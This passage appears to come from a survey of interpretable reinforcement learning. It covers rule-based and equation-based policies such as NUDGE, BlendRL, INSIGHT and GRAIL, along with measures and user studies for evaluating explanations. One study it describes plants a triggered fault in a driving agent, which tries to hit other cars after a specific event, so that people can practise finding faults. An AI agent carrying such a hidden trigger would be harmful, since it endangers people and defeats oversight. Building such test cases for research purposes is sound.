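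The clause for going right also applies at the right-hand edge, with a value of 0.990. The agent therefore walks into the wall about half the time there, which adds roughly one step in the training task. This is why its return is 0.862 rather than the optimal 0.880. The rules explain this mistake only to a reader who also knows how the policy turns values into probabilities.

In the stacking task, the agent moves blocks from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. Training episodes start with all the blocks on the floor. Jiang and Luo point out that no rule applies in this state, so the agent moves at random. Only 12 of the 25 possible moves put one block on another, so these random moves should lower the agent's return by about 0.02, which is most of its gap from the optimum.

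### NUDGE: a network suggests the clauses

The number of candidate clauses grows quickly. With 50 possible conditions, there are 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on predicates instead of whole clauses, so that choosing three conditions separately would take about 150 weights. A design that Bueff and Belle describe gives each condition i a membership weight mᵢ and computes the clause's value as

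Πᵢ (1 − mᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the condition's truth value. A condition with mᵢ = 1 counts fully and one with mᵢ = 0 has no effect. With mᵢ = 0.5, however, a false condition only halves the value, and an ordinary printed clause cannot express this.

In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) use a trained neural agent to reduce the number of candidate clauses. Their system, NUDGE, starts with a general clause for each action and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new clause by how well its action probabilities agree with the network's, divided by a measure of how often its conditions hold, to avoid favouring vague clauses. It refines the best clauses further, then trains their weights on the reward. This training can make the policy diverge from the network's, so the finished rules describe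 the NUDGE agent and not the neural agent that guided the search.

The researchers built three games that require reasoning about objects. In GetOut, the agent fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding an enemy. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one, and in Loot it opens chests with matching keys. Both NUDGE and the neural baseline received lists of objects as input. When the researchers enlarged GetOut and raised the number of enemies to five, NUDGE scored 3.60, while the network scored −20.88, which is close to random play. With new chest colours in Loot, NUDGE scored 5.63 and the network 0.83. In a version of 3Fishes where colour matters instead of size, NUDGE scored 3.26 and the network −0.37, but only after the researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in NUDGE's rules by hand, an easy edit that is impossible to make in a network.

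Delfosse and colleagues also tested how much the weights matter by keeping NUDGE's rules but setting every weight to 1. In Loot, the score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, no better than random play (0.57). They present this as evidence for differentiable reasoning. It is also evidence that the text of the rules can omit most of what makes a policy work. The test may exaggerate this problem, though, because setting every weight to 1 also restores any clauses that training had almost switched off. A fairer test would run only the clauses that NUDGE would print.

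### BlendRL: rules and a network share control

Rules about ladders and divers do not help an agent time a punch or aim a shot. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combine a logic policy, which uses a list of objects z, with a neural policy, which uses the screen x:

π = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z).

The mixing weight β depends on the state and can come from weighted rules. In Kangaroo, one rule gives control to the network when a monkey is near, and another gives it to the logic policy when nothing is around. The network, the logic policy and the mixing function are trained together, with an extra loss term that discourages the agent from relying on only one policy.

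The table shows scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

In Seaquest, the PPO agents shot sharks but never surfaced for oxygen, because surfacing without divers loses reward. BlendRL used its rules to collect divers and surface, and its network to aim.

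Shindo and colleagues also removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. BlendRL still earned some reward in all three games, while PPO earned none. This tests the logic policy more than the whole agent, because the network handles the removed objects. It is also weak evidence of what the agent learned for itself, because people had described the route to the goal in advance.

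### INSIGHT: equations instead of logic

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* that only people who know logic can read a logical policy. Their system, INSIGHT, represents a policy as equations that combine object coordinates using addition, multiplication, squares and cubes. The language model GPT-4 then explains the equations in ordinary language.

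In INSIGHT, a convolutional network first learns to locate objects, using about 10,000 frames labelled by image segmentation models. A neural policy then plays the game and learns from the reward, while the equations are trained to imitate the policy. The reward also continues to train the convolutional network. INSIGHT is therefore partly an extraction method, but the policy and the equations are trained at the same time.

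| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | −7.2 |
| Enduro | 843.7 | 676.9 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,232.6 | 1,184.6 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,665.7 | 1,804.8 | 0 |
| Breakout | 409.6 | 259.6 | 3.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 21.4 |

NUDGE did badly here even though it received the true object positions. But for every game except Freeway, Luo and colleagues adapted rule templates written for another game, so better templates might have raised its scores.

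GPT-4 gave empty answers when it received only the equations, so Luo and colleagues had to describe the game, name the variables and guide the model through the equations step by step. Its explanation of a Pong policy then picked out the most influential variables and showed that the agent responded more to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, the same shortcut that the SCoBot tree had exposed. But it got the movement of the agent's paddle wrong, and one of its claims about when the agent moves up did not clearly follow from the equations. The researchers did not measure how often such errors occur. They also note that the equations cannot express logical operations, which some tasks require.

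### Where the predicates come from

NUDGE's users write its predicates and the functions that calculate their truth values by hand. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the system can approximate a neural policy only if these predicates are expressive enough, and suggest predicate invention as a remedy.

NLRL already invents predicates, but it gives them names such as "pred1", so a person has to work out what they mean. In the stacking task, one of these predicates relates a block to the top block of a column, and Jiang and Luo find no meaningful interpretation for it. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) also applies predicate invention to games. The learner in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) invents predicates for a model of its environment and plans with it, but people still encode the domain by hand.

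Language models can propose predicates with readable names. *ADVENT* (2026) has a language model suggest predicates for ILP tasks and runs them in Prolog to check whether they generalise as intended, though it does not train agents. BlendRL uses GPT-4o to write predicates, their truth-value functions and the rules. Its prompts already state each rule in English, for example that a player to the left of a ladder on the same level should go right to it. GPT-4o therefore mostly translated a strategy that people had supplied, although Shindo and colleagues say that using it removes the need for an expert to supply the predicates, functions and rules.

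The strongest recent attempt to reduce human input is *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), which learns what a spatial predicate should mean in a particular game. For example, being "left of" a ladder in Kangaroo is useful only on the same floor, whereas in Seaquest a diver's depth does not matter. GRAIL replaces the handwritten function for each predicate with a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a truth value.

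Reward alone may not give such a network the right meaning. Suppose a learner swaps the meanings of "left of" and "right of" and also swaps them in every rule. Its behaviour and reward stay the same, but its rules now read as false statements. GRAIL therefore asks a language model to write a general function for each predicate and penalises the learned function for differing from it. The loss is

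L = L_RL + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_align,

where L_align measures the difference over a grid of distances, c sets the strength of the penalty, t/T is the share of training completed, and γ determines how far the penalty fades.

GRAIL first trains the predicates in games without enemies, with the neural policy switched off and the rule weights fixed. It then freezes the predicates and trains the neural policy and the mixing weight in the full game. In the simplified games, GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with handwritten predicates. In the full games, it showed trade-offs between earning reward and reaching the games' main goals.

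GRAIL thus removes the need to write truth-value functions but leaves most of the other requirements in place. It still takes object positions from the games' memory and uses rules that a language model wrote using BlendRL's method. People also choose the simplified games and their rewards.

A predicate's learned meaning can also differ from its name. In Skiing, "left of" became true in a diagonal region above each flag, which helps the agent steer early. The rule "go right if you are left of the flags" is then nearly circular, because "left of" has come to mean roughly that the agent should go right. Predicate names become less informative as the predicates adapt to the reward.

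### Are these policies explanations by construction?

The claim that the learned rules explain the agent's behaviour is strongest for NLRL. Its rules and weights determine its behaviour completely, and in the cliff task they even predict how much return the agent loses. For policies that spread their weight over many clauses, researchers can test the claim by deleting the clauses they would not print, rounding the remaining weights to 1 and reporting the resulting program's return. NUDGE can remove low-weight clauses after training, which shortens the printout but does not show that the shorter program plays equally well.

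Delfosse and colleagues also reply that a differentiable policy can explain individual decisions. They calculate how strongly the chosen action's value responds to each input statement. In one GetOut state, the most important statements were that the agent did not have the key and that the key was to its right. Because this calculation includes the weights, it describes the executed policy better than the printed rules do. However, it is valid only for small changes around one state.

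The rules also leave perception unexplained. INSIGHT's Freeway agent played well even though the predicted object coordinates used in its equations were off by an average of about 15% of the screen's width or height. The variable for a car's position in an equation may therefore not match the car's actual position. Readable rules do not prevent shortcuts even when the object data is perfect, and Blüml and colleagues found that symbolic agents also perform worse when games are simplified.

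BlendRL's rules don't explain the neural network's actions. They can show that the network took control because a monkey was near, but not why it then punched instead of dodging. Shindo and colleagues accept that the neural part is less interpretable, but argue that the agent needs it where its symbols are insufficient. They offer importance maps for this part, which have the same weakness as the saliency maps that failed to reveal the shortcut in Pong. The rules give the network control in moments of danger, which are often the moments a user most wants explained.

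*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau et al., 2026) uses handwritten rules to guide a network early in training, then discards them, partly because logical reasoning slows an agent down. The trained agent's behaviour can therefore no longer be read from the rules, although they improved it. In Kangaroo, ordinary DQN agents never reached the second floor, while DQN agents pretrained this way always reached the fourth. The rule-based controller that guided them reached the fourth floor only 30% of the time.

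### Training rules or extracting them

Training has the advantage of using the reward to correct the rules directly. An extracted program can agree with its teacher in most states and still lose much of the return, as Garrido-Merchán found in cart-pole. Designers who train a program instead can measure and improve the return of the policy they will use, without having to match a teacher.

The more capable systems still depend on neural networks during training. NUDGE needs one to find good clauses. When Luo and colleagues trained INSIGHT's equations directly on the reward, without a neural policy to imitate, performance fell on three of the five games they examined. Object coordinates and short equations seem to make exploration harder, even when they can represent a good final policy.

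Training rules directly cannot replace extraction for understanding an existing network, because the trained rules may solve the same task differently from the network. The same is true of a decision tree found by direct search.

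## Measuring whether the explanations are accurate and help people

Papers often call a method interpretable on the strength of one number, such as the share of actions that a tree reproduces or the count of its nodes. But an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so four questions need separate answers:

| Question | A possible measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
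| Does it match the agent's actions? | Fidelity over a stated set of states | Whether the mismatches are costly, and whether the reasons are right |
| Does it describe the cause? | How often an intervention changes the action as the explanation predicts | Whether a different explanation predicts the same changes |
| Is it small enough to read? | Its length, or the time it takes to work out one action | Whether its terms mean anything to the reader, and whether it is true |
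| Does it help a person do something? | Correct predictions or faults found, compared with people who had no explanation | Whether it helps with other tasks or other people |

### Agreement with the agent's actions

Fidelity scores should be compared with a baseline. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly. Researchers should therefore also report the score of a student that always picks the agent's most common action.

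High fidelity guarantees little about performance, as the earlier bound on lost return implies. In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues found that a decision tree agreed with a DQN in 78% of states but achieved only 45.6% of the DQN's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, agreed in 73% of states and achieved 198.4%. They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but a copy that achieves nearly twice the agent's return must leave out some of the agent's mistakes, so it is an incomplete explanation of the agent.

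A single fidelity score also does not show contradictions or gaps in an explanation. Terra and colleagues, who turn textual explanations into runnable rules, therefore measure how many conditions appear under more than one action and what share of recorded states no condition covers. A reader told "I go left when the speed is low" and "I go right when the speed is low" cannot tell what the agent will do. The runnable rules still select an action because they also use weights and nearest matches, which the text omits, so their fidelity may be higher than a reader could achieve with the text alone.

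### Four measures for sets of rules

Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for the rules that they extract from recordings of an agent. These three sets of rules for the corridor illustrate them:

- **A:** go right if you carry the key; go left if you do not.
- **B:** go right if no key lies in the left cell; go left if one does.
- **C:** go right if you carry the key and are in the middle; go right if you carry the key and are in the left cell; go left if you do not carry the key.

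All three recommend the right action in each of the four states where the agent has a choice.

The activation rate of a rule is

(times the agent took the rule's action while its conditions held) / (times the agent took that action).

In one episode, the agent moves left once, then right twice. The first rule in C applies to one of the two moves right, so its rate is 50%. The first rule in A applies to both, so its rate is 100%.

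Feature coverage is the share of conditions in a rule set that use a given feature. Three of the five conditions in C concern carrying the key, so that feature's coverage is 60% in C, compared with 100% in A.

Syntactic distance compares how two rule sets are written. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of conditions that lead to the same action, the distance is

1 − |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|,

averaged over the actions. A and C share their condition for going left but none for going right, so their distance is 0.5. A and B have no conditions in common, so theirs is 1.

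To get the semantic distance between two rule sets, we apply the same formula to the actions they recommend in each state and average the results. Over the four ordinary states, this distance is 0 for every pair of rule sets. Suppose we add a fifth state in which someone has removed the key while the agent stands empty-handed in the middle. There, A recommends left and B recommends right, so their average distance over the five states rises to 0.2.

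Feature coverage depends on wording, so A and C have different coverage even though they recommend the same actions. The activation rate ignores false alarms. The rule "always go right" has a rate of 100% because it applies whenever the agent goes right, even though it also applies when the agent goes left. Researchers should therefore also report how often the agent takes a rule's action when the rule applies. For "always go right", this is two times out of three.

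### Changes in policy that the return does not show

Veronese and colleagues used the measures to follow agents through training. In the Intersection task, where an agent controls a car's speed as it crosses a junction in traffic, they extracted new rules after every 100 episodes. The rules for speeding up and slowing down had high activation rates. The rate for keeping the same speed was lower, perhaps because the agent does this in many different situations. Over training, the semantic distance to the final rules fell more steadily than the syntactic distance, so the wording of the rules kept varying even when their recommendations changed little.

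In the warehouse task, the overall activation rate more than tripled from about 8% during training. The rate for loading shelves grew substantially, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The two robots' rules also became more similar in the actions they recommended, except for turning right, but the syntactic distance between the rules did not clearly fall.

In the third task, two defenders know which of two landmarks is the goal, and earn reward for staying near it and keeping an adversary away. The defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the defenders learned to cover different landmarks. The distances between agents kept changing after the return levelled off, which suggests that the policies were still changing.

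The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the adversary rarely making these moves later in training. But the rate is divided by the number of times an agent takes an action, so rarity alone cannot reduce it to zero. The rules must also have failed to cover the few remaining moves, unless the adversary stopped moving up and down altogether.

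These distances compare the extracted rules, not the networks. In the warehouse, where the rules matched less than a third of the actions, two similar policies could produce quite different rules by chance. Extracting rules twice from the same network, using different recorded episodes, would show how large this effect is. Researchers can also compare the networks' actions in the same states, which would show directly whether the policy has changed. The rules could then help describe the change.

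### Testing whether an explanation names the cause

Veronese and colleagues also tested which facts the warehouse rules depend on. They randomly changed values in the symbolic descriptions, for example from "carries a requested shelf" to "carries another shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot carried or where the requested shelves were, and least when they changed the other robot's position. The network never received the changed values, so the test shows which facts the rules depend on to match the recordings, but not which facts the network uses.

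*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that rank input features by importance, tests these rankings by changing the agent's input. One test replaces the highest-ranked features with a fixed value, such as zero, and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. If the ranking is right, the action should often change. Another test replaces the lowest-ranked features, which should make little difference. Two more tests measure how much the agent's output changes when the features change slightly, and a fifth checks whether similar inputs get similar rankings. Xiong and colleagues prefer such tests to human ratings, which may be high just because an explanation is persuasive.

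Replacing an input with a fixed value can create a state that never occurs in play. For example, setting a ball's coordinates to zero moves it to a corner of the screen instead of removing it. Changing the game itself is a more meaningful test, as when researchers hid the enemy's paddle in Pong. Researchers can test a rule in the same way by making one of its conditions false, and can test the inside of the network by changing its activations.

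### Using a computer in place of a reader

Human studies are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) estimates how hard a program is to read without them. It uses the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree can still choose actions quickly, because each decision follows only one path through it.

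To make the comparison fair, the researchers first "unfold" each policy into simple Python code that carries out one operation after another. A linear policy for Mountain Car, for instance, becomes three formulas, one for each action, and a series of comparisons to find the largest result. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when their sizes differed greatly.

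Kohler and colleagues copied trained agents into about 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with slanted splits and small neural networks. Their main findings were:

- Trees were easier to read than neural networks by the time measure, but by the size measure, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters.
- No type of policy was best everywhere. A small neural network gave the best trade-off between readability and reward in Lunar Lander, and a tree did so in Pong.
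- Simpler policies did not always earn less. In Lunar Lander, simplifying the policy cost no reward up to a point, and in Pong only the more readable policies solved the game.
- None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. The number of state features was the best predictor of both readability scores.

These measures agree with some earlier user studies, but Kohler and colleagues did not test them on new readers. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person finds the multiplication much harder. The measures also do not reflect what the features mean. Replacing "ball height" with "feature 13" throughout a tree would not change how fast a computer runs it, but a reader could no longer relate the tree to the game. Qian and colleagues' Atari trees have this problem because they test 16 unnamed outputs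 of a neural network.

### What user studies have found

Predicting the agent's next action is a common task in user studies. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) analysed data from 231 people who watched a simulated car on a highway. Participants answered four questions about what the car would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person's explanation presented the same policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, basic text, simplified text or program code.

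People with the tree answered about one more of the four questions correctly than people with either kind of text. Yet they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The format had no significant effect on trust. Some participants found the program code discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task.

People with little computer science experience improved more with the simplified text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the overall advantage of trees, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. The overall result may depend on how the statistical model accounts for experience. No group answered twice without an explanation, so the study can compare formats but cannot separate the benefit of an explanation from that of practice.

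*xSRL* (2024) compared explanations of single decisions, of the whole policy, and of both combined in studies with 270 people, 30 per study. The table shows how often people correctly predicted a navigating agent's action.

| Explanation | Unsafe agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Whole policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding explanations of single decisions to an explanation of the whole policy made no difference for unsafe agents, and the gain for safe agents was small enough to be due to chance. With every type of explanation, people predicted unsafe agents less well than safe ones, although unsafe agents are the ones users most need to understand.

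A summary of a team of agents can help people by showing how the agents' tasks fit together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave some people a diagram with a table of each agent's tasks and a list of rules about their order. These people answered questions about coordination better than those who saw a separate graph for each agent. The separate graphs could mislead people, because each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely joint plan.

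Some studies measure only whether people can follow an explanation. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree and asked which action the tree would choose in four states. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people for the agent's next move "according to the explanation", and whether the explanation was reasonable and helpful. People could answer such prediction questions correctly even if the explanation misdescribed the agent. To test whether people understand the agent, researchers have to compare people's answers with what the agent does, preferably in states where the explanation is wrong, to see whether people notice.

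Finding faults is closer to a developer's work. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a way to test this using a fault that the researchers built in themselves. Their driving agent behaves normally until a certain event, such as being in a particular lane above another car, and then tries to hit other cars. Participants investigated it with either an interactive tool or a fixed summary of its behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a group that received no explanations, which the highway study lacked. It randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, and asked both groups to identify the causes of an agent's failures.

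### When several explanations fit equally well

Even an explanation that passes many of these tests may have equally good alternatives. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrated this with a taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks on the same examples from an optimal policy, varying only the random seed. A program calculated every state that each network could reach and every action it would take there. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically.

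The networks' explanations still differed. When the researchers ranked the input features by how strongly small changes in them affect a network's output, fuel came second for some networks and the taxi's position for others. Both rankings fit identical behaviour, so no one could tell from a recording of the five-job task which network had produced it.

When the task was lengthened to seven jobs, five networks that had behaved identically completed it with probabilities of 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. So they had learned different policies that happened to agree in the original task. But Gross and colleagues did not show that the rankings predict which networks fail. The rankings may also be poor explanations, because all those listed in the paper put the "done" flag first, and that flag presumably changes only when an episode ends.

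Several explanations can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates.

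Researchers tested two candidate algorithms by copying activations from one input's run into another's and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match their steps to neurons. Preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Interventions on activations can therefore rule out wrong explanations without identifying a unique right one, at least in networks this small.

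The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for a large autoencoder trained on a language model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have little effect individually, but together they can describe the same low-dimensional subspace of the activations using different directions. Checking whether features recur is therefore a useful filter that benchmarks for a single autoencoder do not provide, but a feature can recur in every run without influencing the agent's actions.

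The most direct way to choose between explanations is to find a state where they predict different actions and put the agent in it. When the explanations are rules, a program can search possible states for those where the semantic distance between the rules is greatest. In the corridor, it would find the state with the missing key. The search has to include states that ordinary play never reaches, because the rules may agree in all the states that it does reach.

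Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. If two sets of rules recommend the same action in every state the environment can produce, these people can use the shorter set. Someone who plans to change the environment has to test the agent in the new conditions first.
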